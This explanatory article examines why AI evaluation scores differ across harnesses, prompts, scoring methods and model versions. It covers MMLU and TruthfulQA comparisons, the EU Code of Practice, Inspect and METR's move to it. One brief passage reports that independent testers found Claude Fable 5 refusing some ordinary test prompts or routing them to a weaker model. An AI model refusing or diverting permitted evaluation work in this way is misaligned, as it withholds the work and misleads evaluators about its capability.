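# Reproducibility of AI evaluation results across labs, harnesses and model versions

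## What Apollo Research asked for and what reproducing an evaluation means

An evaluation, or eval, is a test that gives an AI model a set of tasks and scores its behaviour. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or harmful requests that the model ought to refuse. Software called a harness gives the model the tasks, collects its answers and grades them. AI companies publish scores when they release a model, and companies and regulators also use them to judge whether a model needs safeguards before release. A result is reproducible if people who repeat the test get the same score, apart from differences that chance would explain. They may get a different score because the model answers differently the second time, their software presents the question differently, or the company has changed the model without changing its name.

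### Apollo's argument and its evidence

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, made the case for worrying about reproducibility in *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’*, posted on 22 January 2024. AI companies had begun to write Responsible Scaling Policies, commitments to add safeguards once evaluations find certain capabilities, and Apollo expected that laws might one day tie risk thresholds to particular evaluations. If an evaluation keeps a model off the market, the developer can lose a lot of money and may go to court, where whoever ran the evaluation will have to defend the result. Apollo did not think the evaluations of 2024 could be defended in court, and pointed out that even shoes are bent repeatedly to test when the material wears out.

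Apollo described three stages that most scientific and engineering fields pass through, using aviation as its example. In a nascent field, people are still exploring and share few standards. Aviation was at this stage at the start of the twentieth century, when pioneers mainly wanted planes to fly at all. A maturing field has informal agreement on good practice, but not enough to base comprehensive laws on, as in aviation between about 1920 and 1950. A mature field has formal standards and statistical confidence estimates, and everyone knows what follows from a given result. Apollo called this stage "ready for law" and said aviation reached it around 1960. Apollo thought evaluations of dangerous capabilities were still very young.

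To mature, the field would have to establish whether it is measuring the right quantity and how much its results can be trusted. Reproducibility is part of the second question. A test for violent language that catches only the most blatant examples measures the wrong quantity, even if its scores are consistent.

Apollo wrote little about reproducibility itself in the post. It listed six questions that a mature field should be able to answer, one of which was how to make evaluations more replicable and reliable, "e.g. consistently get the same results for reruns". It proposed no procedure for doing so, and its evidence was about what happens when somebody changes the prompt, which is a slightly different issue.

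Its most striking figure comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which varied colons, spaces, line breaks, capital letters and the labels on answer options while keeping the worked examples in the prompt fixed. In the worst case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by 76 points between formats that mean the same thing. Across 53 tasks, with ten random formats for each, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. Formatting also changed which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, it trailed by at least two points under a different format about 14% of the time.

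Apollo also cited Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of academic subjects. Relabelling the options from (A) to (1), or adding a space between the option and the answer, moved accuracy by about five percentage points in Apollo's quotation. (Anthropic's own page has "~5% change", which on a score of 60% could also mean three points.)

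The last example was a dispute from late 2023. Google announced that its Gemini Ultra had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, using a new prompting method called uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought. With a simpler method, which has each model reason through a question 32 times and takes the majority answer, GPT-4 was still ahead. Days later Microsoft introduced another method, Medprompt, with which GPT-4 narrowly beat Gemini Ultra's record on the same questions.

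None of this involves two harnesses or an updated model. Apollo did not discuss either issue, which other people raised. Anthropic had touched on the harness problem, complaining that AI developers implement MMLU inconsistently and that some use methods known to raise scores.

The figures themselves are now out of date. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven newer models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates and concluded that much of the sensitivity came from the grading. They blamed rigid answer matching, which marks a correct answer wrong when the model phrases it unexpectedly, and likelihood scoring, which takes the listed answer the model assigns the highest probability instead of letting it write one. Sclar and colleagues had used a form of likelihood scoring for their main results and exact matching as a check, so the criticism applies to both.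 Some sensitivity remains. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by roughly 2%, far less than 76 points, and that variation of this kind is enough to reorder a leaderboard.

By Apollo's scheme, the field has moved a little. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) repeated the demand for a science of evaluation and made consistent measurement one of its criteria. In 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, still described consistent practices for reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Later that year, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, issued joint guidance called *Best Practice*. Voluntary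 guidance that governments agree on looks like the start of the maturing stage.

### From question to score

Suppose two competent evaluators want to know how well the same model does on the same test. Between the question and the score each of them makes a series of choices, and one full set of those choices is a configuration. They can part ways at any of these steps:

1. The tasks. Evaluators may take the whole test or a sample. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a rule of thumb, tuning the prompt on 70–80% of the items and reporting the score on the other 20–30%. Two evaluators who both follow that advice and split at random will report on different questions.
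2. The prompt, which includes the instructions, the number of worked examples, and the order and labels of the answer options.
3. The model snapshot, meaning one fixed, dated version of the model. A product name is no substitute. In 2026 independent testers of Claude Fable 5 found that it refused some test prompts or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.
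4. The server. Two providers can host the same model with different limits on the length of the input, or with its weights rounded to fewer digits to save memory (quantisation). A provider can also get the chat template wrong, so that the model receives the conversation in a layout it does not expect.
5. Sampling settings. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, and many models also have an adjustable reasoning effort. A temperature of zero ought to remove the chance, but outputs still vary, partly because of how the provider batches requests together.
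6. Answer extraction. Under generation scoring the model writes an answer and the harness has to find its choice in the text. "B" is easy. A paragraph that weighs B against C and leans towards B is harder, and two harnesses may read it differently. Likelihood scoring avoids the text altogether and measures something else.
7. Grading. A program can compare the answer with a key, or a second model can act as judge. The judge has its own prompt, snapshot, server and sampling settings, so most of this list applies again.
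8. Averaging. Take a model that solves every task on half of its attempts. Its mean score is 50%. If the evaluator counts a task as solved when any of four attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@4, the same behaviour scores about 94%.

The Network advises keeping the full logs and recording the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and every setting. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) sets a shorter minimum for publication: the exact prompt template, the decoding settings, the policy on item order, the number of prompt variants and the rule for aggregating scores. That list covers how evaluators administer the prompt but omits the model snapshot and the server, so a reader with only that list could not tell whether either one caused a mismatch.

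### Reruns and reimplementations

A rerun means running the same code on the same model again. If the original team does this, any change in the score is run-to-run noise, the variation that remains when nobody has changed anything on purpose. Another party would use their own machines and provider account at a later date, so their rerun may show that the result depended on something the original team never wrote down.

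A reimplementation is the same test written again in different code. If it produces the same score, the score does not depend on the quirks of one harness. When the scores differ, the cause is often unclear, because either version may have a bug, or the published description may have omitted a choice that each programmer made reasonably but differently. Scores for the same model on the same test have differed between harnesses for such reasons. A shared harness, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, lets a second party rerun the test instead of reimplementing it.

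Apollo Research asked only about reruns. Getting the same result on a rerun is the least demanding standard of reproducibility, because a harness with a faulty answer extractor can produce the same wrong score every time.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science sensibly advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate large discrepancies, which may come from a badly configured server. But an evaluator who stops fixing the setup once the scores match has found only the errors that pushed the score away from the published figure, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

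### How much two scores can differ by chance

Before anyone looks for a cause, they need to know how large a gap luck alone would produce. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that the evaluators might have asked. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

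$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. With 300 questions and a score of 60%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/300}$, or 2.8 points, and the interval is about ±5.5 points.

The standard errors of two independent scores add in quadrature when the scores are compared. If two labs each draw their own 300 questions and both score about 60%, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2.8^2 + 2.8^2}$, or 4.0 points. The 95% margin of error is then about ±7.8 points, so scores of 60% at one lab and 67% at another are compatible with no real difference.

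A rerun on the same questions should come closer to the original result, because luck in the choice of questions cancels out and only luck in the answers remains. Miller separates the two with an idealised case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The choice of questions then contributes a variance of 1/12 and the answers contribute 1/6. With 300 questions, the difference between two reruns has a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times (1/6)/300}$, or 3.3 points, so two flawless reruns would differ by no more than about 6.5 points 95% of the time. Asking every question four times and averaging the results halves this range. A model that nearly always gets a given question right, or nearly always gets it wrong, would show much less noise.

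The same reasoning helps when comparing two models, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard error of a single score at 50% accuracy is about 4 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that comparing models question by question and averaging repeated answers reduces the standard error of a difference to 1–2 points.

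Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make reruns more consistent. On a true/false test, if a model answers a question correctly 51% of the time at normal temperature, it will always get that question right at temperature zero, and if it answers correctly 49% of the time, it will always get it wrong. The reruns then agree, but in Miller's example the variance from the choice of questions triples. Lowering the temperature also means the evaluator measures a model that behaves differently from the one people use.

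Published error bars tend to be too narrow. The formula behind them assumes that questions are independent, but many tests ask several questions about one passage. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test of this kind. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

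No version of the standard error formula accounts for a change in configuration. Adding questions shrinks the standard error but does not reduce the effect of a different prompt or server. With 10,000 independent questions, the interval around a 60% score is about ±1 point, so a five-point gap between two evaluators must have a cause somewhere in the eight steps.

### What the EU requires

The legal link that Apollo anticipated now exists in Europe. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a voluntary code that the Commission lets developers follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed its chapter on safety and security. The Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, the date given in the Future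 of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Under Measure 4.2 of the safety chapter, signatories release a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable (Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text). Evaluations inform that decision. The official document, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires evaluations in the full risk assessment to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It defines reproducibility as the "ability to obtain consistent model evaluation results" with the same data, code, computational methods and test conditions, so that outside researchers can check the findings or build on them.

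This definition describes a rerun by the developer or somebody else, so a score that falls sharply in another harness could still satisfy it. Variation in conditions falls under internal validity, where the examples include repeated runs "under different conditions and in different environments". As proof of reproducibility, a developer may point to a successful reproduction by independent third parties, give its data, code and documentation to the EU's AI Office, or rely on publicly available interfaces, standards and tools. The list joins these options with "and/or", so a developer could argue that it has met the requirement before anyone outside has repeated the test.

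Chance matters most in the exemption from independent external evaluation. A developer can skip this evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model already judged acceptable. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant light benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error". If each model is tested on a separate draw of 300 questions, a new model that is really five points more capable could easily score the same as the reference model. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* gives no figure for a negligible margin, or for the "sufficiently wide safety margin" that signatories must leave for measurement error.

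## One model and one test scored by several harnesses

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that the AI company Hugging Face ran, noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored far lower on MMLU there than in the company's own paper. The leaderboard used the LM Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab. Meta had adapted the code that MMLU's creators at Berkeley published with the test. Hugging Face ran several models through both, and through HELM, a harness from Stanford. These are four of the results in Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*:

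| Model | HELM | Berkeley code | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7% | 63.6% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3% | 58.4% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1% | 55.8% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6% | 26.2% | 33.3% |

No fixed correction converts one harness's scores into another's. LLaMA 65B scored about 15 points lower in EleutherAI's harness than in the other two, while GPT-NeoX 20B, which was near chance in those two, scored seven points higher. Falcon 40B ranked third of these four models in HELM and first in EleutherAI's harness.

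All three harnesses showed the model five worked examples first, and their prompts barely differed. EleutherAI's prompt left out the opening line that names the subject and put the word "Choices" above the options, and HELM's had an extra space. The scoring differed more. The Berkeley code compared the probabilities of the four letters A to D and took the highest as the model's answer. HELM took whatever the model was most likely to write next and gave a point only if that was the correct letter. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, letter and text together.

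HELM and the Berkeley code scored answers differently and still agreed on LLaMA 65B to within 0.1 points, so full-answer scoring probably caused the discrepancy. This is an inference, because Hugging Face did not change one thing at a time. EleutherAI's contributors then rewrote their version of MMLU to match the Berkeley code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard. Anyone who wants to reproduce an MMLU score from that year therefore needs to know the harness's version as well as its name.

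### How three scoring methods can disagree

An invented question, with invented probabilities, shows the mechanism. Why does ice float on water?

A. It is cold  
B. Its molecules pack less densely than those of liquid water  
C. It contains salt  
D. It repels water

The correct answer is B. Suppose the model gives the word "Ice" a 40% chance of coming next, B 25%, A 20%, C 5% and D 4%.

- Letter likelihood compares only the four letters. B beats A, and the model gets the point.
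- Full-answer likelihood multiplies the chance of each letter by the chance that the model then writes that option word for word. A long option leaves more room to stray, so say the chance is 50% for B and 90% for the others. B ends up with 12.5% and A with 18%. The harness records A, which is wrong.
- Generation scoring lets the model write. It begins with "Ice" and might continue "is less dense than liquid water", which a teacher would accept. A harness that searches for a letter finds none and gives no point.

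A variant of full-answer likelihood averages over tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that models process. If every word and full stop is one token, B averages 84% per token and A averages 71%, so B wins again.

### Three packages in 2026

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) ran a similar comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model. It gave three packages the same nominal configuration: no worked examples, no randomness in the model's output, 300 questions and the same random seed. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and BBQ tests for social bias.

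| Package | TruthfulQA | BBQ | What it scored on TruthfulQA, according to Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness 0.4.5 | 0.460 | not included | likelihood of each full answer |
| HELM-lite 0.5.5+ | 0.617 | 0.910 | likelihood of prompt and answer joined together |
| Inspect 0.3.21 | 0.677 | 0.683 | likelihood of each letter |

Each package drew its own 300 questions, and Li and colleagues did not make the packages use the same ones. Two separate draws of that size can differ by about eight points by chance, so the six-point gap between HELM and Inspect on TruthfulQA may be sampling noise. The gaps of 16 points between lm-evaluation-harness and HELM on TruthfulQA and 23 points between HELM and Inspect on BBQ are too large for chance alone to explain. Some of the shared settings also had no effect. Turning off randomness, for example, changes nothing under likelihood scoring,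 because the model generates no text.

The last column may be wrong about HELM. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) says that in the same HELM method, Multiple Choice Joint, the model generates the letter as text. If HELM also did this on TruthfulQA, it used generation scoring, and Li and colleagues misdescribed one of the three packages. They used a version of Inspect from August 2024, so its scores are poor evidence about Inspect today. They also could not separate the causes of the gaps without editing the tests' code, and they offer the comparison only as an illustration. It does support their modest conclusion that disclosing a configuration does not guarantee the same score in another package.

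### How often two models swap places

For their main experiment Li and colleagues wrote their own harness and varied the prompt, the number of worked examples, the sampling settings and the scoring method. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two other open models of similar size, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, on five tests. To measure how often a ranking reverses, they take two models and a set $C$ of configurations, and count the configurations in which one model scores higher ($N_+$) and those in which the other does ($N_-$). The measure is

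$$\frac{\min(N_+, N_-)}{|C|}$$

Suppose model A is ahead in seven of 12 configurations, model B is ahead in four, and they tie in one. The measure is 4/12, or 0.33, because a third of the configurations reverse the more common ranking. Zero means the ranking never reverses, and the maximum is 0.5.

On TruthfulQA, the least stable pair of models scored 0.479, with 23 of 48 configurations ranking the two in one order and at most 25 in the other. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, the highest score for any pair was only 0.292, but all six orders of the three models appeared in the grid. All six also appeared under generation scoring alone, so mixing scoring methods was not the cause. Without the fairly high sampling temperature of 0.7, five orders remained.

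A lead of one question counts as much as a lead of fifty in this measure, and each test had only about 295 questions, so some of the reversals must be noise. Li and colleagues checked for this on TruthfulQA by redrawing 80% of the questions three times in four of the configurations. They found one tie and no reversals. They did not repeat the check on XSTest. An evaluator could honestly publish any of the six orders, but some of the orders probably rest on differences too small to reproduce.

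### A grid of 26 configurations

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) tested 12 open models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 configurations. In 24 of them, which combine four prompts with six orders of the options, the model writes its answer. The other two use likelihood scoring. Google's Gemma4-31b scored between 31% and 89% depending on the configuration, and four different models each ranked first in at least one. Parupudi concludes that the choice of harness determines which model ranks first.

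That claim is stronger than the results support. Gemma4-31b won 16 configurations and qwen3-14b won eight. Llama3.3-70b won one configuration by one question, and mixtral-8x7b won one by three questions. Parupudi reports these margins and calls the order of those two a coin flip.

The 24 generation configurations are also not 24 independent trials, because they reuse four prompts. With two prompts that label the options with letters, gemma4-31b won by at least 158 questions under every option order. With the prompt that numbers the options from 1 to 4, qwen3-14b won every time, by at least 91 questions. With the fourth prompt, the two models were nearly level, with margins of 7 to 27 questions. The well-supported finding is that replacing letters with digits changes the winner.

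Gemma4-31b's winning score was 87–89% with the plain letter prompt but 60–63% with digits. The harness cut every answer off after eight tokens and marked it wrong if it could not find a label, a kind of rigid matching that Hua and colleagues criticised. Parupudi recorded how many answers the harness failed to read but did not separate them from wrong ones in the analysis. The model may have chosen worse answers when the options had numbers, or it may just have become too wordy to give a label within eight tokens. An evaluator who tried both prompts would notice the drop and look at the transcripts before announcing a winner.

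The two likelihood configurations are odder still because they do not show the model the options. The harness adds each option to the question in turn and picks the one with the highest average probability per token. Developers train chat models to reply to a user, which is different from continuing a text, and a question containing "which of the following" makes little sense without the list. Under this method, mixtral-8x7b rose from 11th place to first. If readers reject the method for chat models, two winners remain instead of four. Parupudi accepts that readers may do so, but the finding that the scoring method turns more correct answers into incorrect ones than prompt wording or option order does also depends on these two configurations.

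Parupudi also argues that models next to each other on the leaderboard are practically tied on the questions both answer stably, so the unstable questions produce the ranking. The definition of stability nearly guarantees this result. A question is stable for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26. Two models can therefore differ on a question that is stable for both only if one is right every time and the other is wrong every time, which will rarely happen with models of similar ability.

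### Timeouts and cut-off prompts

Harnesses also differ in how they handle runs that go wrong. In SWE-bench, a model tries to fix faults in real software, and the tests run on its fix can time out. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) compares how the code of four programs handles these timeouts. The official harness counts the task as a failure, a program called verifiers may retry and recover it, and in SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent it can be missing from the results. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks and ten others time out, it scores 50% when timeouts count as failures and 56% when they are left out.

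On MMLU, the problem is prompts that exceed the model's length limit. Masters and colleagues found that lm-evaluation-harness and Hugging Face's lighteval cut off the beginning of these prompts and record the answer as if the model had seen the whole prompt. Both log a warning, but neither counts how often this happens. Li and colleagues' own harness had a worse version of this bug. It cut off the end of long prompts, which removed the question and kept the worked examples. After they fixed this and seven other bugs, one score changed by 51 points.

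Masters and colleagues inferred the behaviour of these programs from their code, not from fresh runs. They did measure how different counting rules changed the scores of outputs that other people had already published. Two SWE-bench entries that both used GPT-4o differed by 15.6 points when missing answers counted as failures and by 13.3 points when they were excluded. On τ-bench, a test of tool use in customer service, changing the grader moved scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores moved by one point or less on two tests with simple outputs, HumanEval and GPQA, a set of science questions.

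Their catalogue of 37 discrepancies needs checking before anyone reuses it. It lists a gap of 10.5 points for Falcon 40B on MMLU and cites Hugging Face, but Hugging Face's table gives a gap of 3.1 points. Their audit of 50 code repositories is more useful. It found that none of the repositories reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score.

### Different measurements under one name

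Li and colleagues point out that their three packages scored different things. On this view, three groups of programmers built different measurements under the name TruthfulQA, so nobody failed to repeat a measurement.

The objection is right about likelihood and generation scoring. A model can rank the correct answer highest among four and still never write it, and an evaluator may have good reasons to care about only one of these abilities. But the objection does not apply to labelling the answer options with digits instead of letters. Nobody runs MMLU to find out whether a model can handle numbered lists, so if numbering the options lowers its score by 25 points, the test is measuring something its designers did not intend. The objection also doesn't help readers, who see two figures labelled "MMLU" and compare them.

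Harnesses that give different scores may still rank models in the same order, which is a weaker kind of reproducibility. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own implementation of several tests with HELM's published results and found that the order often held. The scores could still differ greatly. Llama-2-7B, for example, got 17.6% on EntityMatching, against 85.1% in HELM. The paper treats differences in score as normal and a change of order as a sign that the test is measuring something other than ability. This rule is sensible, but the comparison had only three models in common with HELM, and three models will fall into the same order by chance one time in six.

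### One protocol or a range of scores

Stanford CRFM responded by fixing one protocol for MMLU. It gave every model the same five worked examples per subject, used the same prompts for all of them except Claude, and published the raw prompts and answers. This makes scores comparable and lets others rerun the same evaluation. The protocol is still one choice among many and may suit some models better than others. The exception for Claude also shows how hard it is to treat every model identically.

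Hugging Face considered choosing the implementation with the highest average score, reasoning that it would bring out the most ability. That would have meant using letter likelihood, which may help weak models too much by ruling out every answer except the four letters. It also requires probabilities that companies do not always reveal for closed models.

Parupudi would rather report a range, along with the share of questions that a model gets right in every configuration. This requires running the test many times. The range also depends on who picks the configurations, and Li and colleagues warn that a developer could choose a flattering set. Gemma4-31b's range of 31% to 89% is too wide to reveal much about the model, and its lower end may reflect the harness more than the model. Most software is also not ready for this kind of reporting. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards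 Evaluation Engineering* that only 22.8% of 57 harnesses quantified the uncertainty of their scores.

A fixed protocol is better for comparing models or checking a published score. Reporting a range of scores across configurations is worth the extra work when a decision depends on the result, provided the evaluator first removes configurations that mostly fail because the harness cannot parse the answers. If the test is for a dangerous capability, the top of the range matters most, because someone who wants to misuse the model will keep trying prompts until one works.

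### Larger and closed models

Most of this evidence comes from open models, and much of it from small ones. Li and colleagues repeated four configurations with larger versions of two of their models, Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-1.5-34B. The spread between the highest and lowest scores shrank sharply on three of the five tests. For Qwen, it fell from 35 points to 7 on XSTest, but it grew from 49 to 63 on TruthfulQA and stayed at about 45 on BBQ. The Yi models showed the same pattern. Larger models may be somewhat less sensitive to configuration, but two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend.

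With closed models, evaluators often have to use generation scoring because they cannot see the probabilities. This removes one large source of disagreement, but when the model works as an agent, its scaffold can introduce another. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and control loop that let the model act over many steps. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, with a standardised scaffold, and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code.

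## Agent tests on shared software: METR's move to Inspect and Terminal-Bench

The three packages that scored TruthfulQA so differently each used its own version of the test. If two labs share one harness and one copy of the test, that source of disagreement largely disappears, but agent tests have others. An agent runs commands on a computer, sometimes for hours, so its score also depends on the scaffold, the computer's memory and any software it downloads during the run.

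### How Inspect runs a test

Inspect is an open-source harness that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released in May 2024. Each Inspect test has three parts. The dataset is a table of inputs, each with a target answer or grading guidance. The solver produces a final answer from each input, and can be anything from a single model call to a full agent scaffold. The scorer compares the final answer with the target.

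The worked example in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation is a version of the Sally-Anne test, which checks whether someone can recognise other people's false beliefs. In one item, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The solver tells the model to reason step by step, collects an answer, and then has the model criticise its own work. The scorer uses a model to grade the result because the answers are likely to be too wordy for simple matching. Two labs could use the same dataset and scorer and still get different scores if one of them dropped the self-criticism step.

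Inspect logs every run. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, each log records the model, the solvers, the generation settings, the token counts, any errors, and each item's input, output, target and score. By default, Inspect keeps the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. To check exactly what the provider received in later calls, an evaluator has to turn on full logging before the run.

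An agent's shell commands usually run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Inspect controls from outside. Each item gets its own sandbox, so one attempt can't change another's files. The evaluator can set the number of processors, the memory and the network access. Keeping the software inside the same is harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* explains that the default sandbox starts from a Python package whose label stays the same when its publisher updates the contents. To get identical software later, the evaluator has to pin the package by its digest, a fingerprint of its exact contents.

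Inspect also changes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* lists 11 versions between 6 and 31 October 2026. One fixed two scorers that gave full marks whenever the target answer was reduced to an empty string. Another changed the order of text and images in some prompts, and AISI warned that the affected baselines "may shift on rerun". An Inspect score therefore needs a version number as much as a 2023 MMLU score did.

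### Checking a test against its published score

In 2024, AISI, the non-profit Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute launched Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests for Inspect. Agent tests had been slow and complicated to set up, and Allaire promised in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that anyone could now run them against any model with a single command. Most of the tests are reimplementations, so the maintainers need a way to check whether each new version behaves like the original.

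*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the check used to maintain more than 70 of these tests. Contributors run leading models on part of the test and compare the scores with the published ones. A deviation of more than 5% calls for an investigation. Deviations this large are fairly common because the original researchers have not published details such as the temperature or the exact endpoint they called. Some of the original code also has bugs, so a faithful copy will give different scores from a corrected one.

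When running the whole dataset costs too much, contributors check a random subset, capped at $100 or 10–20% of the data. Suppose the published score is exactly 60% and somebody runs a perfect reimplementation on 100 random questions. The standard error is 4.9 points, so the result will miss a five-point tolerance about a quarter of the time. A faulty version whose true score is 55% will pass about half the time. Inspect Evals' later instructions, *Make an Evaluation Report*, set the budget at the full dataset or $5 per model, whichever is cheaper, with a minimum of 20 items. With 20 items the standard error is 11 points, so the check can reliably catch only large faults, such as a scorer that rejects every answer.

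Agent tests have few tasks, and an agent may fail all of them. A broken tool can produce the same zero score as a weak model, so Abbas and colleagues require contributors to read the logs when an agent scores zero. I trust that step more than the 5% rule.

By 2026, Inspect Evals had stopped accepting code for new tests. Its *Technical Contribution Guide* still asks people who fix existing tests to compare results with the original, document any discrepancy and raise the version number if scores could change. For new tests, authors keep the code in their own repositories, and a register points to one exact version of it. Inspect Evals checks that each listed test exists, has a dataset and a scorer, and matches its description, but comparing its scores with published ones is optional. The register makes a rerun easy, but a listing is weaker evidence that the test matches the original.

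### METR's two harnesses

In January 2026 METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own, moved its best-known measurement from Vivaria, a harness it built in 2023, to Inspect, and published results from both harnesses. The measurement, called the time horizon, is the task length at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a human. METR changed the tasks at the same time, removing 15 of the original 170, adding 73 and revising 53.

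To separate the two changes, METR compared five models on the old tasks in both harnesses, and three of them on the new tasks as well. These are the time horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not run | not run |
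| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not run | not run |

The confidence intervals are wide, with Claude Sonnet 4.5's running from 56 to 247 minutes in Vivaria and from 71 to 437 in Inspect. Most of that width comes from chance in the choice of tasks, which cancels out when comparing harnesses on the same tasks, so METR also compared success rates task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference. METR suspects the gaps come from the scaffold, including its prompts, which changed along with the harness.

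GPT-4o's loss of three minutes was statistically significant, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain of 42 minutes was not. This can happen because the significance test uses average success rates, whereas the time horizon comes from a curve fitted to them. Only 14 of the old tasks would take a person eight hours or more, so a few lucky runs on long tasks can probably raise a strong model's horizon a lot without much effect on its average.

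The two harnesses gave nearly the same results on the new tasks, so the effect of the software is hard to summarize in one number. For o3, moving to Inspect lowered the horizon by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. The effect of the new tasks also varied by harness, raising o3's horizon by 23% in Vivaria and by 53% in Inspect. METR attributes most of the change in its published estimates to the tasks and to random noise, and a smaller share to the software. Results for the three models tested on both task sets in both harnesses are consistent with that, but three models is a small sample.

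### What the new tasks did to the trend

GPT-5's published horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. GPT-5 was not in the paired comparison, so the change in software could explain some of the rise. The software did not change for a March 2023 version of GPT-4, which METR tested on the new tasks in Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew it. That model's horizon still fell by 35%, from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, which could be due to the new tasks, chance or both.

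The new estimates were lower for older models and higher for newer ones, which made progress look faster. Among models released since 2023, the time horizon had doubled every 165 days by the old estimates and every 131 days by the new ones. Over a year, that means 6.9-fold growth instead of 4.6-fold. The new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR points out that this interval covers the variation expected from drawing entirely new tasks, whereas the two task sets overlap heavily. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

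The two trends also rest on different models. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Of the rest, some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and others had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. For the trend since 2019, METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time was 196 days, as before, but because the earliest estimates were reused, this is weak evidence that the longer trend is stable.

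### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 the estimates moved again, without any new runs. METR models the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person time $t$ as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is 50%. The fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty on $\beta^2$, which made every curve too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the available tasks, so its curve reaches 50% near the end of the data or beyond it, and a shallower curve gets there later. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Earlier models changed less.

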